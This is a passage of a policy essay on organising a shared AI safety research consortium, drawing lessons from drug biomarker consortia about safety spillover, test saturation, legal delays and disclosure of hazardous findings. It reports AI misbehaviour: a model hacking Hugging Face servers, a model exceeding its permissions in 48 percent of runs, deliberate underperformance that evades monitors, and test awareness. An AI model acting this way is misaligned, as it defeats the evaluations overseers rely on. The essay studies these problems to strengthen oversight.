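| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
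| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the three safety tests at the top look much like more tests of ability. About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied had this problem. A lab could raise its score on them by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

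The formula used to measure a safety property can matter as much as the property itself. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On a language test, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so a model can improve on it without getting better at judging its own confidence.

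The models in this study are now old, and the correlations may have changed. The bigger limitation is that the study measured whether more capable models score better on safety tests, while a consortium needs to know whether a safety technique makes a model more capable. To test this more directly, researchers could train one copy of a model with the safety technique, give another copy the same amount of ordinary training, and compare the two on safety, ability and customer preference. A funder could pay for a small version of this experiment before asking rivals to share the technique.

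Funding for safety research makes the distinction more important. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require labs to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, ideally in the open. Regulators could then face the same problem, because somebody would have to decide which work counts as safety research.

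*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a rule that fixes the share of compute reserved for safety research. In the model, setting that share before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. Gan assumes the size of this spillover, so the model shows why it matters but not how large it is.

### Sorting safety work by spillover

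The evidence supports a rough ordering of the techniques. It is strongest for training models to follow instructions, and much of the rest of the ordering depends on judgement.

| Kind of work | Likely spillover | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Low | Expert opinion on reporting standards |
| Tests | Low, except for ways of getting a model's best performance | Expert opinion, plus the effect of a simple prompt |
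| Monitoring | Low to medium | Reasoning about how it works |
| Interpretability | Perhaps medium, but very uncertain | Reasoning about how it works |
| Training to resist misuse | Low to medium | Indirect evidence from correlations |
| Training to follow instructions | High | The InstructGPT comparison |

Knowing that an AI agent deleted a customer's files doesn't by itself help anyone build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues think protocols, including standards for reporting incidents, are suitable for cooperation even between rival governments, because they mostly consist of common knowledge. Incident records are more sensitive than the standards because they can reveal how a lab builds and runs its models.

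Tests measure a model without changing it, and Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on them is unlikely to advance AI directly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an "area of mutual interest". But to find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can, and the techniques for doing that can also improve the product. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

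A hard test also gives developers a target, which is welcome if the test measures honesty but less so if it measures skill at breaking into computer networks. Similarly, one respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research on forecasting when models will gain new abilities would enable advances with harmful uses, which could cancel out the safety benefit. This was only one person's view, but it is plausible, because a lab that can predict the results of training can also choose better training runs.

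Monitoring means watching what a model does in use and flagging or stopping dangerous actions. A monitor is usually separate from the model, so it doesn't make the model more capable. It could still make the model easier to sell, because a bank might trust a monitored agent with work that it wouldn't give to an unmonitored one. A monitor that reliably spots bad code could also grade code while the lab trains its next model. Labs could reduce this risk by sharing ways to test monitors but not the monitors themselves. Bucknall and colleagues think that joint work on testing monitors avoids some of the risks of testing models directly.

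Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers find an internal pattern that appears when a model lies, they can use it to catch lies. They might also use the same tools to find and fix the cause of a model's arithmetic mistakes. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability and anomaly detection, which is close to monitoring, because neither had well-established tests. Labs can at least develop interpretability tools on models whose weights are public, and share them without revealing anything about their own models.

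Training a model to follow instructions is close to product development, while removing its knowledge about biological weapons deliberately makes it less capable. Jailbreak resistance is somewhere between the two. It correlated negatively with capability, so more capable models did not resist jailbreaks better, and a method that improves resistance probably does more than raise general ability. Business customers may still want a model that strangers can't manipulate, which would give a lab a reason to keep the method private.

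### Whether spillover is really a problem

Some people see spillover as an advantage, because labs will adopt a safety method without any pressure if it also improves their products, as training from human feedback does. Labs are likely to neglect methods that make a model slower, more expensive or less helpful, much as pollution controls made cars more expensive.

This is a good argument against avoiding safety research just because it has spillover, but it doesn't make that research easier to share. If anything, it suggests that a consortium should concentrate on work with low spillover, which labs have less reason to do alone and lose less by sharing. Labs would still need a regulator or a buyer to make that work worth doing.

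A consortium could still help spread a high-spillover method to labs that haven't worked it out. Their models would become safer, but also more capable. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those models already were and how soon the labs would have found the method anyway.

Others argue that safety research must add little to capability overall because few researchers work on it. If safety researchers make up a tenth of a lab's research staff, and each contributes a tenth as much to capability as other researchers do, they account for only about 1 percent of the lab's progress. That may be a fair estimate for the average project, but a single method can contribute far more, as human feedback did. A low average also wouldn't reassure a lab that is deciding whether to give a particular method to a particular rival.

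Labs also publish a lot of safety research, including some with high spillover into capabilities. OpenAI published its InstructGPT method even though the technique made for a much better product. But published papers are a biased sample, because they leave out whatever the labs decided to keep private. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings on AI research show that at least one lab withholds evidence relevant to safety for competitive reasons.

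A funder mainly needs to know what a consortium would add to what labs publish anyway. It could ask each lab to describe, in general terms, some safety work it has not published and what would persuade it to publish that work. If the labs can't think of any such work, an ordinary research grant may do as much good as a consortium.

### Ways to share only part of the work

The simplest compromise is to share tests but keep training recipes private. Each lab would run the same test and fix its own model. Several labs might then solve the same problem separately, and a lab that couldn't solve it would get no help. If the test depends on sensitive methods for getting a model's best performance, an honest broker could apply them and give each lab only its own results.

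Labs could also share what they have learned from private data without sharing the data or their models' weights. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how four companies did something similar for drugs and chemicals. BASF, Merck Healthcare KGaA, Novartis and Sanofi wanted to predict the results of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a chemical causes mutations. Each company trained a small model on its own compounds and shared only a file of summary numbers. The file was plain text, so staff could check it for secrets before sharing it.

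The group then combined the four models. One version raised a warning if any model predicted a mutation, and another required at least three to agree. The researchers also trained further models to weigh the four predictions. The combined models did slightly better than the best single model and much better than the worst ones. A larger project, MELLODDY, used a more complex method to let ten drug companies learn from more than 2.6 billion confidential data points.

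AI labs could try this with monitors. Each lab would train a monitor on its own incident records, and an honest broker would combine the alarms. Suppose each of four monitors catches 60 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, independently of the others. Stopping an action whenever any monitor flags it would catch about 97 percent of the dangerous actions, but would stop about 8 percent of the harmless ones. Requiring three alarms would almost eliminate the false alarms, but would catch only about 48 percent of the dangerous actions.

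The monitors would probably share some blind spots, so the real gain would be smaller. They would also be harder to check for secrets than the chemical models, because a large AI model can memorise parts of its training data and its weights are harder to inspect than a short text file. It would be safer for the broker to run the monitors and return only the alarms.

Labs could also delay sharing a method. Suppose a training method earns a lab an extra $2 million a month while nobody else has it, and rivals would work it out in a year. Sharing it immediately would cost the lab $24 million, while waiting nine months would cut the cost to $6 million. But the other labs would then get the method only three months early, so the benefit of sharing would shrink too. Delay works better when a method loses its commercial value before its safety value, as might happen if a lab is about to replace the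 model the method was designed for.

An honest broker makes several of these arrangements easier. Sarntivijai and colleagues say the broker should be neutral, secure and already known to the companies. They add that a non-profit wins trust more easily, and that the broker can give members another reason to take part by cleaning and analysing their data.

But a broker can only protect what members put into a project. The eTOX companies wanted better toxicity predictions, which Lhasa could give them while still hiding the chemical structures. In joint research on a training method, members want the method itself, and a broker can't hide that from them.

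If the method is also commercially valuable, a foundation or a group of rival labs could pay the lab that found it to release it immediately. In the example above, they would have to offer at least $24 million. The release would make the other labs' models more capable as well as safer, so the funders should first check whether releasing a less commercially valuable part of the work, such as the test that revealed the problem, would provide most of the safety benefit.

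## Planning for science that changes faster than a consortium

Even if labs agree to share a test, they have to finish it while it is still useful. The kidney project took more than ten years, and its tests still worked at the end. An AI project that took half as long could produce a test for models that almost nobody uses by then.

### The two timetables

*Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) used the FDA's public database to time the stages of biomarker qualification. For the 12 projects submitted since November 2020, the FDA took a median of 13.4 months to review the opening letter of intent, against a target of three months. Applicants then took a median of 32 months to write a qualification plan, and the FDA took 14 months to review it. The database doesn't show how long the FDA takes to review the final package, but the agency's target is 10 months.

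AI companies release new models much faster than that. OpenAI publishes a safety report called a system card with each flagship model. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The gaps were 69 and 75 days, an average of 72. The table projects that pace over the time it takes to qualify a biomarker.

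| Stage of qualification | Months | Projects measured | OpenAI flagship releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 13.4 | 12 | 5.7 |
| Applicant writes the plan | 32 | 16 | 13.5 |
| FDA reviews the plan | 14 | 13 | 5.9 |
| FDA reviews the final package | 10 (target) | None | 4.2 |
| Total | 69.4 | | 29.3 |

The total is only a rough illustration, because medians can't strictly be added and each of these comes from a different set of projects. (Friends of Cancer Research, where Collins and colleagues work, gives 31 months for the plan in its own summary, which would make the total about 68 months.) The total also leaves out the time applicants spend running studies after the FDA accepts their plan, so a complete project would probably take longer.

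A recent case suggests the estimate is about right. In December 2025 the FDA qualified AIM-NASH, software that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a fatty liver disease. FDA (2025) calls it the first AI drug development tool to qualify. Its developer, PathAI, began the process more than five years earlier, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*.

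The count of 29 models is even rougher, because it projects five months of releases by one company over almost six years. It also treats GPT-6.2, which some people would call an update, as a new generation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 thirteen months later. At that pace only about five generations would pass, though even five would be enough to make a test out of date.

An AI consortium could do the science faster, since it doesn't need animals or patients and could try a new test on twenty old models in a few days. But much of the delay in drug qualification is administrative. Even if the FDA had met its targets of three months for the letter and six for the plan, the total would still have been 51 months.

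AgencyIQ reports that the FDA has attributed some of the delays to staff shortages. Michael Montalto, formerly PathAI's chief scientific officer, said the company also lost time because it didn't understand what validation the agency would accept. An AI regulator could easily have both problems, especially if it had to compete with the labs for experts.

### Tests that stop working

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. If a consortium had sent this exam to a regulator as slow as the FDA in January 2025, it would have received a reply to its letter in about March 2026 and would still have been writing its plan that November.

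A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

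The same thing happens to safety tests. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI has dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, because recent models had saturated them. For the same reason, it had already added harder tests of how models respond to unsafe requests.

A saturated test can still be useful. A perfect score on a hacking test is a clear warning, although it can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. Old safety tests can also show that a new model has got worse. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found such a case before the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version with its external filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although a comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. OpenAI then supplied a version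 that refused all of them.

Test awareness is a harder problem. An injured kidney leaks KIM-1 whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses passages from OpenAI's system card that report more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as awareness grows, so he thinks a new model with the same scores as the old one may be less safe.

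Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already run into this with GPT-6 Astra. The model rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo said these results "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, a publication about AI.

One of OpenAI's results shows how hard such scores can be to interpret. After one of its models hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked targets outside its permission 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or Astra may have recognised that it was being tested, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI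 revised it to say more clearly that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors detecting it. This evidence comes mostly from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra does this without being told to. But a consortium still can't rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether a low score is genuine.

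Drug tests also become dated in some ways. When laboratories switch to new instruments, for example, they have to check that the new ones measure the biomarker accurately. But the evidence linking the biomarker to the disease can remain valid, as Friends of Cancer Research points out in its 2026 white paper. AI researchers may have to recheck both the instrument and what its readings mean, because the model they are measuring has changed.

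### Legal procedures that take months

Companies unsure whether a joint project would break antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security says these often take months, which is too slow for urgent work. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about two flagship models during a five-month wait.

A notice under the research act is quicker because the companies don't need the government's approval, but it protects only the activities it describes. If a group files a notice about prompt injection and later decides to study sabotage, it may have to file again. The group could describe its work more broadly, but that would give its lawyers more room to argue about what the notice covers.

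New legislation is even slower. OpenAI has released two flagship models since senators introduced the Schiff and Banks bill in July. Even a company's internal legal review can take long enough to discourage busy researchers from requesting it, according to Just Security, and the burden is heavier for startups. Labs could save time by having their lawyers review a whole research programme at the start, then quickly check each new project.

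### A general contract and short projects

PSTC already works somewhat like this. Sauer and colleagues describe a standing body with six working groups, most of which focus on a single organ or tissue. An AI consortium could have groups for hacking, deception and monitoring, all under one general contract. The contract would settle who can see confidential data, who owns the results, when members can publish and which subjects they must not discuss, such as prices and launch dates. A new project would then need only a short description and a budget.

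Suppose a contract takes six months to negotiate and a test takes three months to build. A consortium that builds four tests one after another needs 36 months if it negotiates a new contract for each, but 18 months if one general contract covers all four.

Members would be less sure what they were joining. A lab can't estimate how much competitive edge it would lose from a project that nobody has proposed yet, and its lawyers can't fully assess the antitrust risk. The contract should therefore let each lab opt out of individual projects, though some projects may then have too few members to go ahead.

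The projects can be very short. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and gave OpenAI its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. The work took 18 days and led OpenAI to change the model.

SecureBio could work that quickly partly because it already had tests, along with earlier models' results for comparison. Building a test and learning what its results mean take longer. A short project also leaves little time for a second team to repeat the work, as the drug companies did with one another's kidney tests. If a consortium skips that step, it should publish its first results as provisional and pay another team to repeat the work afterwards.

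### Expiry dates

A regulator or auditor could accept a test for a limited time, such as a year. The approval could end early if any model scored above 95 percent, or if testers found signs of test awareness in more than 5 percent of runs. These thresholds are illustrative. Testers would miss models that recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a low rate of visible awareness wouldn't prove that the test still worked.

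Expiry dates make planning harder for the labs. A lab might prepare its model for one test and find that the regulator requires another by the time the model is ready. Expiry dates also make it difficult to tell whether models are getting safer over the years, because their scores come from different tests.

Running older models on each new test would help people compare them with newer models. On 22 September, 19 days after it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it published Astra's results on the new versions. People can compare those results with later models' results on the same tests.

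A consortium also needs to have replacements ready. If a test takes $T$ months to build and approve, and then lasts $L$ months, the consortium must keep about

$$n = \frac{T}{L}$$

tests in development at any time. At the drug programme's pace of 69 months, a test that lasts a year would require about six. If the consortium and the regulator could finish a test in six months, they could start work on each replacement halfway through the life of the current test.

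A test that is useful for less time is also worth less to the labs. In the invented example of the deception test, a lab valued a trusted test at $40 million. If that value assumed five years of use, a test that lasts only one year is worth about $8 million. Joining the venture still costs $7 million, but the 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of success is now worth only $1.6 million. The lab would stay out unless the consortium could produce later versions cheaply.

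### Provisional endorsement

Regulators can also encourage work on a test before they approve it, as the FDA and its European counterpart do with Letters of Support. The idea for these letters came partly from the agencies' discussions with PSTC, which was the first group to get one from both. PSTC also posted summaries of its data online so that companies could decide whether to include the biomarkers in their own studies.

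A letter like this from an AI regulator might encourage labs to run a new test and share their results, which would help the regulator decide whether to approve the test. Until then, a lab couldn't rely on it, because the regulator might still reject the test or ask for different evidence when the lab wanted to release a model.

That uncertainty makes the letter worth less than a firm promise. In the earlier example, a promise to accept the deception test doubled the test's value to $80 million, and the lab gained $9 million by joining. If a provisional letter gives the test an even chance of acceptance, the test's expected value is $60 million. The 20 percentage points are then worth $12 million, and the lab gains $5 million after costs. With no endorsement, it would gain only $1 million.

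Regulators could also approve a test in stages. Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* reports complaints from drug companies that qualification is a single decision at the end of a long process. Friends of Cancer Research proposes four levels of recognition in its 2026 white paper. At the lowest, the FDA would confirm only that a tool measures something reliably, and at the highest, any company could rely on the biomarker for a stated use. According to the white paper, Congress would have to change the law first, because current law defines qualification as one decision. If Congress creates an AI regulator, the law could allow approval in stages from the start.

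At an early stage, an AI regulator might treat a failed test as a reason to investigate without treating a pass as evidence of safety. That would be cautious, since a false alarm might delay a lab by a few weeks, while a false pass could lead to the release of a dangerous model. But labs would have little reason to pay for a test that could only cause them trouble. The regulator would have to offer something in return, such as a deadline for deciding whether a pass could count too.

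### Approving the procedure instead of the test

The most promising remedy is to approve a procedure for making tests, so that the consortium can replace the test questions without seeking new approval each time. There is a precedent in medical device regulation, where a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will check them. Friends of Cancer Research suggests a similar approach for biomarkers. According to AgencyIQ, former FDA official Tala Fakhouri has proposed letting the agency approve a measurement method separately from its uses, which other groups could establish later.

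For the network intrusion test drafted earlier, the procedure might work like this:

1. Every three months, an honest broker builds 300 new networks with software flaws that became public in the previous three months.
2. The broker runs the test on several older models, including some that can break into such networks and some that can't. If the test can't tell them apart, the broker starts again.
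3. Every lab with a model due for release that quarter takes the same test under the same conditions.
4. The broker retires the networks at the end of the quarter and keeps the results for comparison.

OpenAI did something similar by itself after GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. It worried that the model might have seen the flaws during training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, as OpenAI explains in its account of Astra's development. The flaws were in V8, the software that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, so the test could distinguish between models again. (Astra also found and used two flaws that were not publicly known.)

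Twenty flaws are too few for a precise score, however. The margin of error, at 95 percent confidence, is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ is the number of independent items. A model that succeeds on half of 20 items has a margin of about 22 percentage points either way. Cutting that to 5 points would take nearly 400 items, and there may not be that many suitable new flaws every quarter.

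The regulator could no longer examine each test before labs use it. One quarter's networks might also be easier to attack than the next quarter's, so a lab could look more or less dangerous depending on when it finished its model. Results from older models would help the broker correct for this, but less so as new models moved further ahead of them. The regulator could limit the risk by inspecting a few tests at random and making its approval of the procedure expire after two or three years.

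Models can't rely on remembered answers when the questions are new, but they can still recognise a test. Tasks from real work might make that harder. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rival labs can't repeat that test because the tasks are private. An honest broker could test every member's models on samples of real tasks from several labs, if the labs were willing to share them.

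Even then, nobody could be sure that a model hadn't noticed it was being tested. A regulator could start by approving procedures for tests of hacking and other abilities, where test awareness matters less. For deception, it could issue a provisional letter and hold off on approval until researchers can better tell when a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

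## Handling findings that are dangerous to publish

An honest broker that tested models on computer networks every three months would soon hold a collection of successful break-ins that criminals would want. The kidney project never produced anything like that. Drug companies kept secrets to protect the owner of the information. In eTOX, a company could hide a compound's structure because a rival might copy it, and publishing the structure would have hurt only that company. PSTC could publish its finished tests without helping anyone do harm.

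Publishing some AI safety findings would help attackers, no matter who owns the findings. For example, publishing a way around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons is dangerous even if the lab that made the model has no objection.

### Two reasons for secrecy

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted these risks into types. One type is the "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's know-how, which eTOX had to manage. Another is the "enemy hazard", the risk that information will strengthen someone who may want to do harm. A finding that shows how to get around an AI model's safeguards creates an enemy hazard.

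Commercial secrets and dangerous findings need different remedies. A lab may release a commercial secret if someone pays it enough or the secret goes out of date. But a working attack is dangerous to publish until somebody fixes the weakness, regardless of payment.

Bostrom also distinguishes hazards by how much information it takes to cause harm. Specific data, such as a full set of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards, can be dangerous. Sometimes the general idea is enough, because an expert who learns that a kind of attack works can fill in the details. Even a survey of published attacks can do harm by drawing attention to the most effective ones. Deleting the technical details from a paper therefore doesn't always make it safe. But Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. He set out to classify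 these risks, not to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his classification isn't enough to decide whether to publish a particular finding.

Labs may also describe a commercial secret as a dangerous one. A lab that would share the finding with a rival's safety team under a secrecy agreement is probably worried about attackers, while one that wouldn't is probably worried about competition. This test doesn't always separate the two motives. For example, Anthropic's redactions of METR's study of AI-assisted research protect the company's lead, but someone who thinks such research is already moving dangerously fast could also defend them on safety grounds.

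### What the Frontier Model Forum has built

The FMF's members spent about a year working out with their lawyers what they could share. In March 2025 the FMF announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all of them had signed a voluntary agreement. It covers three categories:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data
- threats from people who try to break into models or manipulate them
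- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons or serious hacking

Only members could take part. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that they had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It planned to develop other resources that would be useful beyond its membership but too sensitive to publish, and to try sharing information with frontier labs that aren't members.

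The FMF also restricts how members may use what they learn. Its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety tests and incident response plans. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because an engineer who hears that a rival's model has a surprising new ability can't forget it when planning the next training run.

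Outsiders can check very little of this. In the brief, the FMF credits the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gives no figures and doesn't say which firms contributed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, called the details of the agreement's use "unclear". For the kidney project, anyone can look up how many of the rat studies came from Novartis and Merck. The FMF could publish similar counts, along with how long members typically take to fix a flaw, without helping an attacker.

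### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Labs test whether their models can find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private online. They do this for much the same reason they test hacking ability. In the second half of 2026 these tests produced several findings, which the labs disclosed in very different ways.

Anthropic published the first findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, and explains that neither affected any system in use.

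Anthropic took more care over its next results, on the mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. It gave them to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The cryptographers released their own review the same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They concluded that, against the current US standards, the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which were already far from feasible.

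The labs have not published the third set of findings. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) released a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They didn't name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were mathematical, posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new quantum-resistant standards.

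The public had heard about the problem three days earlier, on 2 December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Its technology chief confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

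The lack of detail left an "information vacuum", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026). People online speculated that the main forms of encryption were completely broken and that banks would be exposed within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

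Better disclosure wouldn't have prevented all of this. Rumours were already spreading on the weekend of 28 November, before any lab or agency had announced anything. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading a computer scientist's prediction. But the labs and the government could have agreed on the reassuring facts before 2 December and released them with the warning. Telling people that the new standards were unaffected would have helped an attacker very little.

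Soon after the findings, the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this line of work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so, according to *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had just defended such research in their joint statement, citing *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), which argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may be right, but adversaries can also steal discoveries they haven't made themselves. A consortium working on dangerous abilities should decide in advance what it will do with its staff and money if a government asks it to stop.

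### Deciding what to do with one finding

Suppose a consortium finds prompts that get past the safeguards of most leading models and get them to help with a biological weapon. The members have to decide who needs to know, and each group needs a different amount of detail.

| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards teams at every affected lab, including non-members | The prompts, and how often each one worked | The same day |
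| The responsible government agency | The severity and the models affected, with the prompts if it needs them | The same day |
| An independent reviewer | Everything | Within two weeks |
| Small developers with similar safeguards | A filter or other fix, with instructions | As soon as it works |
| The public | That the flaw existed, how serious it was and how fast each lab fixed it | After the fixes |

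The safeguards teams need the actual prompts to check that their fixes work, but most other people don't need them. The members might publish the method later if the fixes have held up and publishing it wouldn't help someone find the next flaw.

An invented example shows why the size of the first group matters. Suppose the labs need three months to fix the flaw, attackers have a 3 percent chance each month of finding it by themselves, and each organisation that receives the prompts has a 2 percent chance of leaking them during that time. If the consortium tells $n$ organisations, the chance that attackers get the prompts before the fix is

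$$1 - (0.97)^3(0.98)^n$$

This risk is 19 percent with six organisations and 50 percent with thirty. The consortium could instead give the prompts to six labs and a finished filter to the other twenty-four. A filter can also reveal what it blocks, but it reveals less than the prompts would. Telling nobody is worse, because nobody would fix the flaw, and attackers would have a 52 percent chance of finding it within two years.

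Some weaknesses never become safe to publish. A lab can update a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a flaw in a model with public weights may be permanent. Cryptography has a similar problem. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move to new cryptographic standards by the end of 2030, about four years from now. If attackers had a 3 percent chance of finding a weakness each month, they would have a 77 percent chance of finding it by then. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and no upgrade will protect what they have already copied. Keeping such a weakness secret helps only if defenders use the extra time.

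### Choosing a channel

The consortium can combine several channels, and the table in the previous example does so. Each has a different weakness.

| Channel | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | A few groups need the details and others only need a fix | Every organisation in the top tier can leak |
| Honest broker | Labs need a result but not the material behind it | The broker becomes an obvious target for thieves |
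| Government | Defenders are spread across a country, or the finding affects national security | The government takes over the timing |
| Delayed disclosure | Defenders can fix the flaw before the deadline | Some flaws take years to fix or can't be fixed |

Tiered access is close to what the FMF does now, with its members in the top tier. It works quickly because the people who can fix the problem talk to each other directly. But the members have to trust each other, and a lab may hesitate to describe a flaw in its own model to rivals that could tell customers about it.

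An honest broker would suit a test whose questions are themselves dangerous, because it could hold the questions, run the models and return only scores. Biology is an obvious subject for such a test, since even a list of what a model should refuse to explain might help someone do harm. C-Path never needed this kind of security, so a drug consortium's broker would be a poor template for security, though still a good one for neutrality.

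The cryptography group is more an outside reviewer than a broker, but it shows that independent experts can assess sensitive work quickly. According to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026), its 21 listed members serve in a personal capacity. An Anthropic researcher announced the group but said it was independent. When it launched, its website didn't explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. A standing consortium should settle those questions before it has a finding to review.

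Governments can reach defenders that no industry group could, as the NSA did with military networks and the British agency did with the public. But the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, according to the Axios report that Mowshowitz cites. The NSA's job also includes breaking other countries' codes, so it may want to keep some weaknesses secret.

The FMF warns in its May brief that companies will share less with each other if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It therefore keeps sharing separate from regulatory reporting, and it wrote in its slides for a government workshop that month that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. This separation protects candid conversation, but it means the government learns about findings below the legal threshold only if a company chooses to disclose them. A consortium could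 reduce this problem by agreeing with an agency beforehand which findings it will always pass on.

Software security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The deadline puts pressure on slow companies. In AI, this kind of delayed disclosure would work well for a jailbreak that a lab can block, but badly for knowledge that makes biological weapons easier to build, because no patch would make that knowledge safe to publish.

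### What secrecy costs

Regulators could find weaknesses in the kidney studies because they had the data. If a consortium keeps its data secret, mistakes may go unnoticed for years, and members can take credit for weak work because outsiders can't examine it.

A reviewer can easily check some findings without learning how the lab reached them. If a lab says it has completely broken a code, the reviewer can set it a fresh challenge and see whether it succeeds. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that smaller improvements are harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof, but it often takes a human expert to tell whether the lab has proved the right thing. Most AI safety findings are even harder to reduce to a simple pass or fail. To find out whether a deception test worked, a reviewer would need the test, the models and the results.

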